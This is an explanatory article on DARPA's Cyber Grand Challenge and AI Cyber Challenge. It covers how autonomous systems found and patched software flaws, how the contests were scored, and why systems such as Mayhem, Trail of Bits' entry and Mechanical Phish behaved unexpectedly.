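# What DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge and AI Cyber Challenge showed about the predictability of autonomous cyber systems

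## The two contests and how they were scored

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC, 2014–2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC, 2023–2025) were competitions in which computer systems had to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military, ran both. Seven systems competed in each final, and their builders could no longer intervene once it had begun. In the 2016 final, the systems worked on small programs DARPA commissioned for the event and attacked each other's copies of those programs. In the 2025 final, they worked on real open-source software, used language models among other tools, and did not attack each other.

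Some of what the machines did surprised their builders. The builders had tuned their systems to collect points, so a decision that looks like poor security can make sense as a way to score. Without knowing the scoring formulas, it is often hard to tell whether a surprise came from the machine, the rules or an ordinary bug.

### What a cyber reasoning system does

DARPA calls such a machine a cyber reasoning system (CRS). To see how it works, suppose a program accepts login messages. Each message must start with the four letters LOGN, followed by one byte that gives the length of the user's name, and then the name itself. The program copies the name into a 64-byte space without checking that the stated length is 64 or less. Anyone who sends a message with a stated length of 200 makes the program write 136 bytes past the end of that space, over whatever data is next to it.

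The system first has to find this flaw. One way is fuzzing, which runs the program on many generated inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, alters them a little and tries again. Once a fuzzer has a message that starts with LOGN, it will soon produce a bad length, since 191 of the 256 possible values of the fifth byte are too large. Getting the four letters is harder, because blind guessing produces them only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

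Symbolic execution calculates the input needed to get past such obstacles. It treats the input bytes as unknowns, follows the program along a path, collects the conditions on that path (the first byte equals L, the second equals O, and so on) and passes them to a solver, which returns a message that satisfies them all. The method is hard to apply to large programs because the number of paths grows very fast with program size. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the team weighed the two methods for its 2016 system, Mechanical Phish. The team combined them in a component called Driller, where a fuzzer and a symbolic-execution engine pass inputs back and forth.

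By 2025 there was another route. A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search the source code, run the program, read the result and try again. An agent can read the login code, notice that nothing limits the length, and construct a message that exploits the gap. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code and records of all seven systems in the 2025 final. They found that the teams whose models produced test inputs all had the model write a short Python script that generates the input, and did not ask it for the raw bytes. Five teams also fed the results of their agents back to the fuzzers, including failed attempts, because a near miss is a good starting point for random changes. (Many of these authors belonged to Team Atlanta, which won that final, and others came from rival teams or from the organisers. They had unusually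 good access, and they were not outsiders.)

Both contests used the term proof of vulnerability (PoV) for an input that demonstrates a flaw. In 2025 the login message only had to crash the program reliably, but in 2016 a crash alone scored nothing, and the input had to show control of the program or leak a secret from it. To prove a leak, the PoV had to report four contiguous bytes from a page of random data in the program's memory, according to *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, Legitimate Business Syndicate's instructions for the people who wrote the 2016 test programs.

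The patch for the login program is one line that rejects any stated length above 64. A patch that rejects lengths above 32 would also stop the crash, but it would lock out every user with a long name. A patch that rejects only the length 200 would block the message the system found, but not other messages that cause the same crash. The system therefore has to test each patch by installing it, replaying the PoV, and checking that the program still answers ordinary messages properly. According to Zhang and colleagues, all seven systems of 2025 did this in a loop in which a language model proposes a patch, the system builds the program and replays the PoV, and any failure goes back to the model for another attempt. Six of the seven also ran the software project's own test suite. The 2016 machines had the harder job of patching and testing compiled programs without the source code.

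### The 2016 final

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge. The seven finalists met in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, alongside the DEF CON hacker conference, on what DARPA's *CGC* describes as a purpose-built, air-gapped network (one with no outside connection). Time stamps in Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, show that the final started at 16:00:45 UTC and ended at 01:13:17, a little over nine hours later, after 96 rounds. Team Shellphish count 95 rounds, and DARPA elsewhere gives a length of nearly twelve hours.

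The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system made only for this contest. A program on DECREE could make just seven requests of the system: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, allocate memory, free memory, and get random numbers. Programs had no files and could not store anything between runs. An ordinary operating system offers hundreds of such requests, and a tool that analyses a program has to model each one the program uses. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE was the main reason the contest was feasible with the technology of the time.

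Each machine defended its own copies of the same programs. A round lasted at least five minutes. Up to 30 programs could be in play at once, each for at least ten rounds. In any round a machine could submit replacement programs (its patches), PoVs against its rivals' copies, and rules for filtering network traffic. The machines had no direct contact with each other. They sent all submissions to a central server, and the organisers launched the attacks, starting in the round after a PoV came in. The organisers also sent each program ordinary traffic to check whether it still worked, and measured its time and memory use.

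Every team could download every other team's replacement programs and filter rules, a format that Legitimate Business Syndicate's *CGC Glossary* lists as "consensus evaluation". This was meant to stop machines from relying on obscurity, since a rival could look for holes that a patch had left open.

The score for one program in one round, as Team Shellphish give it, was a product of three numbers:

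score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and was the lower of two scores, one for whether the program still worked and one for how much slower or larger the patch had made it. Security was 2 if no rival had exploited the program in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation rewarded attack and ran from 1.0 to 2.0. It was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals whose copies of the program the team's PoV had exploited, so a PoV that worked against two of them gave 1.33. A team's total was the sum over all programs and rounds.

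For a single program the formula gives these results:

| What happens in the round | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, and no rival succeeds | 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 200 |
| No patch, and at least one rival succeeds | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| The team is installing a patch | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| A flawless patch is running | 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 200 |
| The same, and the team's PoV beats all six rivals | 100 | 2 | 2.0 | 400 |

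The zero comes from a rule about downtime. If a machine submitted a patch in round 10, its program was out of service in round 11 and the patch went live in round 12. During the downtime, nobody could attack the program, and the team could not score by attacking rivals' copies of it. If rivals would otherwise have exploited the program in every round, leaving it unpatched earns 100 points a round. Patching it earns 0 during the downtime and 200 a round afterward, so the team draws level after two rounds and is ahead from the third. If no rival had a working exploit, even a perfect patch loses the team 200 points that it cannot win back.

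The formula multiplies the three numbers so that a program that does nothing, though perfectly secure, scores zero. IEEE Computer Society's *House Rules* (2018), a summary of an article on the scoring, lists the aims as encouraging automated reasoning about software, discouraging collusion and cheating, and representing real-world constraints.

Before the final, the builders did not know the whole scoring formula. A patch could add up to 20 percent to the program's file size and 5 percent each to its running time and memory use without penalty, but DARPA had not disclosed how it would penalize larger increases. Team Shellphish presume that DARPA wanted to keep teams from gaming the scores, and report that the secrecy created a great deal of uncertainty about patching. They also found overhead so hard to measure on their own machines that they gave up testing it during the game. Even the overall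 formula was hard to find. The blogger fuzyll, in *The Only Winning Move*, noticed that DARPA's broadcast had shown two contradictory versions, then found the formula in a small graphic in the event brochure.

The teams also had little practice. In the months before the final, DARPA's practice server connected to a team's machine at unannounced times and started a game, but all seven teams shared the server, and a session generally lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds. Nobody had seen how the machines would behave over 96 rounds on DARPA's equipment.

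### The 2025 final

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for health research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied language models. A semifinal in 2024 cut the field from 42 teams to seven. The scored round of the final lasted 142.7 hours, almost six days. The systems ran in the cloud, and the organisers revoked each team's access to its own system when the round opened, under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). During the round, a system could reach very little beyond the competition server, the approved language models and the software it needed to build the challenges.

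There were 53 challenges, each a version of a real project such as the download tool curl or the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers scored only the 48 that came with one or more harnesses, which are small programs that feed an input into the project's code. In 16 of these the system had to search a whole project for flaws, and in the other 32 it received a change to the code and had to find any flaws the change had introduced. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Zhang and colleagues count 63 known vulnerabilities in them. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on old real ones, so that they could not have been in any language model's training data. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw and tested whether the systems would find a previously unknown one.

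Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, or $945,000 across all seven teams. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, and no team used up either budget. It also reports that the systems together found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC results* reports that 86 percent were found, which fits 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities that Zhang and colleagues count, so the two DARPA sources probably differ in how many vulnerabilities they include.

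A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points at once | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| PoV: an input that reliably crashes the project | 2 | 1 |
| Patch: a change that removes the flaw and passes the tests | 6 | 3 |
| Assessment of a report: is this alert about a possible flaw right or wrong? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle: a statement that certain findings concern the same flaw | up to 7 | depends on its parts |

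The value of the first three fell steadily over the time allowed for a challenge. The guide gives the multiplier as τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time), so a patch submitted halfway through was worth 4.5 points. For an assessment, the clock started when the organisers sent out the report. They sent 13 reports during the final, five of them false.

A bundle that linked a PoV to a patch earned half their combined points, plus up to 3 more if it also matched them to one of the organisers' reports. If any link was wrong, the reward became a deduction. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7. The guide's wording reduces the report bonus to zero in a faulty bundle, which would make the worst case −4. Under either reading, a wrong bundle could lose a team more points than a PoV was worth.

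The sum of these points for a challenge then went through the accuracy multiplier:

challenge score = (1 − (1 − r)⁴) × (PoVs + patches + assessments + bundles)

Here r is the share of a system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The loss is 0.01 percent at 90 percent accuracy, 6.25 percent at 50 percent, and 12.96 percent at 40 percent. The last two match the rounded losses of 6 and 13 percent that Zhang and colleagues report. The loss is small for a careful system but grows quickly for one that submits many guesses. Suppose that halfway through a challenge a system submits a PoV (1.5 points) and a working patch (4.5), and bundles them correctly (3), for a total of 9 points. If it also submits three useless patches, half of its six submissions are accurate and it keeps 8.4 points. With nine useless patches it keeps 6.2, and with 27 it keeps 3.1.

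The rules for what counted as inaccurate shaped how teams built their systems. A PoV that did not reproduce the crash counted against a team, but a second valid PoV for the same flaw did not, so all seven teams submitted PoVs as soon as they had them. Surplus patches did count against a team. A patch that built but failed the project's functional tests had no effect on the score, because DARPA considered it normal for a developer to revise a patch after a failed test. Systems could also submit a patch for a flaw they had never triggered, which the semifinal had not allowed.

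No machine could attack another in 2025, but one team's PoVs could still affect another team's score. After the deadline for a challenge, the organisers grouped all teams' PoVs by the flaw they triggered, added their own, and tested each patch against every PoV for its flaw. A patch had to stop all of them, so a team could submit one that stopped every crash it knew of and still get no points for it because a competitor had found another way to trigger the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a comparison by one of the finalist teams, notes that PoVs could defeat other teams' patches in this way and reduce their accuracy.

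The 2025 teams at least had the scoring formula in writing, in a version dated 6 June, and three unscored practice rounds under the same conditions as the final. The organisers had also considered what a system might do to gain points. In their guide, they forbid what they call "Superman defenses", such as fixing a memory-release flaw by deleting every instruction that releases memory. They also forbid patches that merely hide a crash from the detection tools, and models that are essentially lookup tables of known flaws. DARPA adds in the guide that it cannot rule out loopholes in the scoring design.

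### Who won

DARPA (2016) published the top three places in the 2016 final and named the other four finalists without ranking them. Verifying third place took until 7 August, three days after the final. The points for 2025 come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Place | 2016: system (team) | 2025: system (team) | 2025 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 |
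| 2 | Xandra (TECHx) | Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 |
| 4 | unranked: Rubeus (Deep Red) | FuzzingBrain (All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 |
| 5 | unranked: Galactica (CodeJitsu) | Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 |
| 6 | unranked: Jima (CSDS) | BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 |
| 7 | unranked: Crspy (disekt) | Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 |

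The prizes in 2016 were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000. In 2025 they were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, as announced in Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025). The accuracy multiplier decided second and third place in 2025. It lowered the score of Theori's RoboDuck by 16.3 points and Buttercup's by 0.6. Without it, RoboDuck would have finished 7 points ahead of Buttercup. Theori's willingness to submit doubtful patches cost the team $1.5 million, the difference between the second and third prizes.

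Both rankings reflect how reliably the systems ran as well as how skilled they were at finding and fixing flaws. Mayhem won in 2016 although it stopped playing partway through, and in 2025 several systems broke down before the end. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in points to stability, and conclude that a low score may reflect a weak system or just an outage.

### Three questions to ask of each case

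People call a machine unpredictable for different reasons, and it helps to distinguish them. Suppose, in the login program example, that a team has given its 2016 machine the rule "submit a patch as soon as it passes our own tests". In round 40 the machine patches the program, and the team's score goes down.

The designers foresaw this action because the machine followed a rule they had written. That makes it a scripted choice, even though nobody could have said beforehand that the rule would fire in round 40 or on this program. No one can predict the next input a fuzzer will try, so if foresight required that much detail, every system in both finals would count as unpredictable from the start. It is more useful to ask whether the designers knew what kind of thing the machine would do in such a situation. That is harder to answer for a language-model agent, because the designers write the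 instructions and supply the tools, but much of the rest depends on the model.

In this example, nobody could have been sure of the outcome. The effect of the patch depended on a penalty for overhead that DARPA had not disclosed, and on whether any rival had an exploit for the login program. The team could therefore know its own rule exactly and still not know whether the rule would gain or lose points. The organisers knew how they would score a patch, and the rivals knew which exploits they had, so each could have predicted a part of the result that the team could not.

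Whether anyone could explain a system's behaviour afterwards depends on the records. The 2016 records are good. During the game, the machines received the marks for their own patches and the scores of all teams, and DARPA released all the code that the machines had produced. A team can use these to work out, for example, that its patch was too slow, or that a round of downtime lost it more points than the attacks would have. The 2025 records are mixed. The rules required teams to record their use of language models, but Zhang and colleagues report that teams uploaded their other records selectively, and that the organisers had designed the logging for live monitoring and scoring, not for finding out later why a system had behaved as it did. They can offer only a likely hypothesis for several of the breakdowns in that final.

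The answers can come in almost any combination. A scripted choice can have a result that no one expected but that anyone can quickly explain from the log. A system can also work as its designers intended and score well without leaving the records needed to explain why it worked.

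## Mayhem stops playing in 2016 and still wins

Mayhem won the 2016 final even though it stopped submitting patches and attacks after about 40 of the 96 rounds. Its developers had not expected it to stop and could do nothing about it during the final. After it stopped, they did not expect to win. Years later, they still had only guesses about the cause.

Mayhem was developed at Carnegie Mellon University, where work on it began in 2010. David Brumley, a professor there, co-founded ForAllSecure two years later to commercialize the technology. Mayhem ran a fuzzer and a symbolic-execution engine side by side, and an expert system (a program that applies rules written by people) decided when to install a patch. Brumley describes the final in IEEE Spectrum's *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. In *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Vamosi interviews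 three of Brumley's colleagues for ForAllSecure's podcast. Both accounts come from the winning team, and they differ on what went wrong. Readers can check at least the timing against the round-by-round scores that DARPA released.

### The lead and the missing traffic

Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* lists Mayhem in round 3 as the first system to prove a flaw in one of the programs. In the scores that fuzyll extracted from DARPA's data, Mayhem overtook Rubeus in round 7 and kept the lead for the rest of the game. After round 39 it was 9,003 points ahead of Xandra, its nearest rival. Nighswander, a member of Mayhem's team, counts 11 programs that it exploited while it was working (*CGC Wrapup Video*, a 2017 mailing-list message). Mechanical Phish exploited 15, the most of any system, but it had the whole game to do so.

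The builders could see very little of this. The organisers withheld the scores until the end, so the builders had only the network traffic that DARPA passed on and the power and temperature readings from the machine's rack. Those readings suggested that Mayhem was working harder than any of its rivals, and the team hoped this was a good sign.

Then Mayhem sent no traffic for a whole round. Nighswander told Vamosi that this made no sense, because the team had built Mayhem to send something every round, if only a dummy attack to confuse the other machines. Mayhem sent nothing in the next two rounds either, though the rack was still drawing a lot of power.

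The team asked DARPA to let them reboot the machine, which they expected to reconnect to the game without anyone touching the software. DARPA refused. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for the agency, explained that the rules allowed a recovery only if the hardware or the organisers' game framework had failed. His staff had paused the game and carried out an audit, and found that neither had. Mayhem, in his words, "had simply stopped playing the game", and the rule of full autonomy meant that DARPA could not intervene.

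Another team member, whom the podcast names only as Ned, called it a normal sort of problem that a team would diagnose and correct in ordinary operation. That is probably right, and it also supports DARPA's decision, because DARPA had designed the final to find out what happens when nobody is available to notice a fault and ask for a restart.

The audience arrived for the last two hours and watched a condensed replay of the day, broken up by live interviews. In one, Alex Rebert, the team's captain, had to tell the presenter how pleased he was with the early lead, although he already knew that Mayhem had stopped. His teammates assumed they had lost and went to hand out their Mayhem T-shirts. During the replay, they saw how fast the score had grown while the machine was working, did some rough arithmetic, and began to think the lead might last. That night, DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary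 Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) called Mayhem only the presumptive winner. DARPA confirmed the result the next morning, after auditing the scores.

### When it stopped

Published accounts differ considerably on when Mayhem stopped. Zurier (2016) reported the day after the contest, in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, that the system crashed more than halfway through. According to fuzyll, Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so rounds. Brumley says it stopped after round 40, and Nighswander writes that it started degrading around round 30.

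The scores settle most of this. For each round, fuzyll worked out what a machine would have earned by leaving every program unpatched and launching no attacks. (This assumes that an attack that worked on any rival's copy would also have worked on the original.) A machine that has stopped should score close to that baseline. Adding up fuzyll's figures by stretches of the game gives the following:

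| Rounds | Mayhem | Xandra | Programs left alone | Mayhem's average margin over the baseline, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–22 | 66,702 | 62,357 | 57,000 | +422 |
| 23–29 | 20,499 | 17,886 | 18,500 | +286 |
| 30–39 | 29,126 | 27,081 | 28,900 | +23 |
| 40–95 | 153,715 | 154,712 | 154,100 | −7 |
| Whole game | 270,042 | 262,036 | 258,500 | +120 |

Mayhem earned its entire margin over an idle machine in the first 40 rounds, and nearly all of it in the first 30. The last clear sign of a useful patch is in rounds 36 and 37, when Mayhem's score fell 100 points below the baseline and then rose 99 above it. A program under attack would produce this pattern if it went out of service for a round and came back secure. Mayhem may have made one more patch in round 49, when its score again dropped by 100 and then stayed at or a few points below the baseline until round 70. From round 71 to round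 94, its score equalled the baseline in every round.

So Brumley's date for the stop is about right, and Nighswander's fits the decline before it. Zurier and fuzyll both put the stop too late.

The scores are less useful for dating the start of the trouble. Between rounds 23 and 30, the number of programs for which anyone had a working attack fell from seven to one, out of 15 in play. Mayhem would have gained little from patching in those rounds even if it had been working properly. Its trouble may also have caused the drop, since it had been one of the strongest attackers. Rebert and Nighswander both suspect that it did.

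The stop is visible in the records of single programs. For a small command shell that Joe Rogers, of the firm Cromulence, wrote for the contest, the archive lists the attacks from round 60 to round 73. Jima and Rubeus attacked the other machines' copies in every one of those rounds without success. Mayhem sent no attacks, not even a dummy. In round 64 Galactica produced an attack that worked against five of its six rivals. From round 66 on it worked only against Mayhem, because the others had put up defences or taken their copies out of service. Galactica broke into Mayhem's copy ten rounds in a row, and in round 73 Crspy and Mechanical Phish also broke in. Mayhem lost at least 100 points on that program in each of those ten rounds.

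Overall, Mayhem lost surprisingly few points by stopping. From round 40 to the end, it outscored five of the six systems that were still playing, and the sixth, Xandra, gained only 997 points on it. Mayhem led by 9,899 points after round 60, more than it had after round 39. Few attacks were succeeding by then, and the other systems kept losing points to patches they did not need. Mayhem won by 8,006 points.

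Mayhem became active again in the last round, when Lunge Technology lists it as replacing a program called NRFIN_00052. Ben Schmidt, who wrote that program, had expected its flaw to be quite challenging for an autonomous system to exploit, but Galactica was exploiting Mayhem's copy by round 73, and Lunge Technology also records an attack on it by Rubeus in round 92. The patch therefore came at least 22 rounds after the attacks began. It probably also lowered Mayhem's score slightly, because Mayhem had to take the program out of service to patch it and the game ended before the patch could earn anything back. Mayhem's score for the last round was exactly 100 points below the baseline, and 100 points is what a program already under attack would have earned if it had stayed in service.

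### A crash or a growing backlog

Brumley writes that the program had crashed, but his colleagues describe it falling steadily behind. Nighswander recalled hearing from contest officials that Mayhem was still sending updates, but for rounds that were already over, and that DARPA's server was rejecting them. In round 60, for example, it might send an update for round 58. More data was coming in than the system could process, and the backlog kept growing.

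A small slowdown is enough to cause this. A round of the final took about five and three-quarter minutes on average. As a hypothetical example, suppose Mayhem normally processed a round's data in five minutes, then slowed to six and a half. It would fall 45 seconds further behind each round, and after eight rounds it would be more than a full round late. From then on the server would reject its submissions, even though Mayhem was still working at 88 percent of the speed it needed.

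The evidence fits a slowdown better than a crash. The rack kept drawing power, the late updates kept arriving, and the machine recovered at the end without anyone restarting it. Nighswander attributes the recovery to luck, saying that one of the last programs stayed in play so long that a submission about ten rounds old was still useful. That is plausible, because each program stayed in the game for at least 15 rounds, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*. One component may still have crashed and caused the backlog, in which case both explanations would be partly true.

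Nobody knows what slowed the machine down. Nighswander thinks a disk in the main database server may have failed. DARPA's audit found no hardware failure, which counts against this, although a disk can become very slow without failing outright. Ned suspects a fault that appears only after a system has been running for a certain time, and says the team had never played a game that long. This seems more likely, because Mayhem ran for at least six times as long as a typical practice session before anyone noticed a problem. But it is only an inference from the timing, and it does not identify the fault.

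The team kept few logs because the final would happen only once and nobody could repair anything during it. DARPA's data release includes readings from each rack's cooling system, which fuzyll found but did not analyse. These readings might show whether Mayhem's workload changed around round 30 or round 40, but could not show which part of the software was responsible.

Mayhem had precautions against other problems. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, writes that Mayhem generated tests for every program it received and ran them on each patch, so that a bad patch would not break the program. It could also move computing power between programs, because the team did not know beforehand whether DARPA would send ten or a thousand. Neither precaution would reveal that the system was falling behind the game.

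The standard protections against crashes might not have revealed it either. Running risky jobs in isolation (sandboxing) keeps one failure from spreading. A spare copy can take over when a regular check (a liveness check) finds that a component has stopped responding. But a slow component still responds, and a spare copy that depends on the same overloaded database will be just as late. A check that compared the round number on each outgoing submission with the current round, and threw away old work whenever the gap grew, would have helped. Such a check is easy to program, but someone has to anticipate this particular failure. The team might have noticed it in a full-length rehearsal.

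### A strong system that failed in the 2015 qualifier

A year earlier, another strong team had lost its place in the contest because it had measured something wrongly. In the qualifying event of 3 June 2015, each system had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, with no opponents. It earned points for every program it patched successfully, and twice as many if it also supplied an input that crashed the original. It lost points if the patched program ran more slowly, used more memory or didn't work properly. ForAllSecure scored more than twice as much as the next team, according to IEEE Spectrum. The public archive has submissions from only the top 13 teams, so it leaves out any system that broke down as soon as DARPA released the programs.

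Trail of Bits came ninth, and only the top seven teams qualified for the final. Its *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the company's system found flaws in 65 programs, the second-highest number of any team, and successfully patched 94. Of those 94, 56 worked perfectly, 30 worked in part, and 8 did not work at all. The system translated each compiled program into an intermediate language, added safety checks, and translated it back, and the patched program needed far more computing time than the original. Trail of Bits had the worst performance score among the top ten teams.

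The company did not know this beforehand. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tune a system to them, and Trail of Bits had to build its own. These gave very different results:

| | Median extra processor time | Median extra memory | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' own measurements | 33% (its worst patching method) | 69% (its worst patching method) | 106, enough for second place |
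| Official measurements | 76% | 28% | 21.36, ninth place |

Trail of Bits concluded from its own figures that memory was the problem, so it changed its patches to use less memory and more processor time, when it should have done the opposite. The scoring made this mistake damaging, because it counted only the worst of three measures (file size, running time and memory) and the penalty grew faster than the overhead. Teams could test their patches on the official tools at two practice events, in December 2014 and April 2015, but Trail of Bits did not have its patching fully working until after the second one.

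To guard against the failure of one of Amazon's data-centre regions, the company ran three complete copies of its system, one in each of three regions. It used 297 servers where 17 would have been enough. No region failed, and the copies did not protect against a measurement error that all three shared.

DARPA could have predicted the result as soon as it ran its own tools on the patches, but Trail of Bits had no way to do so by June 2015. Afterwards, the company could explain its failure almost completely, because DARPA published the official measurements and Trail of Bits could compare them with its own. The Mayhem team never had a second set of figures to compare with its own. A slow database is no harder to understand than a slow patch, so the difference between the two cases lay mostly in the records.

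### Last place against human teams

By winning the final, Mayhem became the first machine invited to DEF CON's Capture the Flag tournament, in which teams of hackers attack each other's programs and defend their own. The three-day tournament began the next day. Computerworld's *Mayhem wins 2m first prize DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* reported beforehand that people did not expect the machine to do well, because they thought humans were better at strategy and intuition.

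That prediction was correct. Mayhem finished last of 15, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winner, Carnegie Mellon's hacking team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555. Brumley was the winning team's faculty mentor, and two of Mayhem's builders, Nighswander and Ned, played for it.

Mayhem finished last, but only 1,321 points behind the next team, and on two of the three days it was ahead of some of the human teams, according to Brumley. He also describes a line of code that the Carnegie Mellon players suspected was vulnerable but could not work out how to exploit. Mayhem produced an exploit for it by keeping track of a combination of branches and program state that Brumley considers far too complicated for a person to follow. In his view, people are better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, and a machine finds only the kinds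 of flaw it has been programmed to look for.

It is hard to say how much of the gap came from skill and how much from another breakdown. In that article, Brumley mentions no technical fault during the tournament, but he also leaves out the one on 4 August.

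## Patches that cost more than the attacks in 2016

Mechanical Phish, which came third, patched nearly everything and was one of the machines that kept losing points to unneeded patches after Mayhem stopped. Its builders later calculated that it would have come second if it had never installed a patch, and that a machine that did nothing all day would also have beaten it. Most of its patches worked, but they mainly protected programs that no rival could attack.

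### Repairing a program without its source code

A programmer with the source code can repair the login program by adding one line. The machines received the compiled version, which has no variable called "length" and nothing to mark where the 64-byte space ends. A machine can look for the instruction that writes past the end and add a check there. It can also leave the flaw in place and change the whole program to make the flaw hard to exploit, which is called hardening.

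Hardening could be enough in the final because a crash alone earned an attacker nothing. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, members of Team Shellphish, explain in *Mechanical Phish* (2018) that a patch had to stop the program from crashing in the 2015 qualifier, but only had to make the crash useless to an attacker in the final.

One of Mechanical Phish's hardening measures protected the return address, a value in memory that determines where the processor continues when a function ends. If this address is stored just past the 64-byte space, an attacker can overwrite it with an overlong name and choose what runs next. The patch scrambled each return address with a random number picked when the program started, and unscrambled it just before use. If an attacker overwrote the address without knowing the number, unscrambling would turn the new value into a meaningless one. A 200-byte name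 would still crash the login program, but the attacker could no longer use that crash to take control.

Other measures shifted the program's data by a random distance in memory, checked the destinations of computed jumps, and cleared memory that a function might read before writing to it. Another measure, specific to the contest, blocked any output containing four consecutive bytes from the page of random data, to keep rivals from proving a leak.

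This extra code takes time to run, so Team Shellphish left some functions unprotected. For example, the team assumed that a function called by more than five others was a standard utility and unlikely to contain a flaw. Even if it did, protecting it would usually have slowed the program too much.

A check placed at the flaw usually runs less often, but the machine has to find the flaw first, and each new flaw needs another patch. For the qualifier, Team Shellphish built a tool that patched this way, replacing a crashing instruction with code that ended the program cleanly. At least one other team that qualified earned points by making the program exit at any instruction that had crashed. Team Shellphish planned targeted patches for the final but never finished them, because it was short of people and worried about replacing the same program too often.

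Mayhem used both approaches, hardening each program and then adding checks wherever it had found a crash. It generated regression tests for each program, which compare the program's behaviour before and after a change. According to Brumley, Mayhem also used these tests to measure how much each candidate patch slowed the program, and chose among the candidates based on the results. Such tests can only catch damage to the parts of the program they run, but they give a machine some evidence before it commits to a patch.

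### Making room for the extra code

Mechanical Phish could insert its changes in two ways. It could overwrite an instruction with a jump to new code, which ran the displaced instruction and then jumped back. This rarely broke the program but made it larger and slower. It could also convert the whole program into assembly language (a readable form of machine code), add the changes, and build it again. This method produced faster programs but was slightly more likely to break them.

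The rebuilding method also let Mechanical Phish remove wasted work. The organisers had compiled most of the programs without optimisation, which left a lot of unnecessary copying in the code. Removing some of it could often offset the overhead of the machine's own protection. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that every program also contained the same PDF file, along with code that read the entire file at start-up. Removing both saved time, but a few programs also used data from the PDF elsewhere, and careless removal would break them. DARPA would not tell the teams whether the programs in the final would contain the file, but they did.

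For each program, Mechanical Phish generated up to three patched versions and submitted the one it estimated would be fastest, which was also the one most likely to be broken.

### How a patch lost points

A patch could lose points because installing it took the program out of service, because the patched program was too slow or too large, or because it no longer worked properly. In a talk three days after the final, Team Shellphish gave two examples of crude fixes that these penalties made useless. A program that exits immediately is perfectly secure but fails the functional checks, and running the original inside a protective emulator would make it too slow.

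The following table shows how these losses affect a program with 15 rounds left. The middle column assumes that no rival can exploit the program, and the last column assumes that a rival can exploit it in every round unless a patch prevents it. The figures exclude points for attacking others. The broken patch scores zero for three rounds: one while it is installed, one while it runs, and one while the machine restores the original.

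| What the machine does | No rival has an exploit | A rival has an exploit throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the program alone | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Installs a flawless patch | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Installs a secure patch with availability of 85 | 2,380 | 2,380 |
| Installs a broken patch and withdraws it | 2,400 | 1,200 |

A team that deploys a flawless patch loses 200 points whether or not a rival attacks, so the patch is worth deploying only if the chance that a rival has an exploit is above about 13 percent. For the patch with an availability of 85, the chance has to be above 41 percent. Both thresholds are higher if the attacks start late, because the patch then prevents less damage.

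Speed therefore mattered a great deal, and Brumley writes in IEEE Spectrum that his team spent much of its preparation reducing the usual overhead of a patch to between 0 and 5 percent. If a patch added more than that, the machine might do better to leave the flawed original running. Because the penalty formula was secret, no team could calculate this trade-off exactly. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues accept that secrecy makes sense when people can adapt during play, but argue that it made sensible decisions about patches extremely difficult in a contest between machines.

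### What happened to Mechanical Phish's patches

Team Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, because teams had crashed about that share in the qualifier and its own system, Mechanical Phish, was exploiting a similar share of DARPA's sample programs during practice. At that rate, patching everything seemed right, so the team had Mechanical Phish install one patch for every program soon after the program appeared.

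Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs in the final. It later withdrew 17 (22 percent), ten because they had broken the program and seven because measured performance had fallen too far. In the team's tests before the final, fewer than 2 percent of patches had broken a program or pushed its performance below 85 percent, the level at which the machine would withdraw a patch.

Because of those good results, the team had decided to skip most of the testing during the final. Mechanical Phish only checked that a patched program did not crash when it received a few fixed inputs, such as the letter B or an empty line. A patched login program that rejected every valid user would have passed. More thorough tests, like Mayhem's, might have caught some of the ten broken patches before they went in. They would have been less useful for detecting patches that slowed programs down,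 because the team's measurements of overhead differed from DARPA's by about 10 percent.

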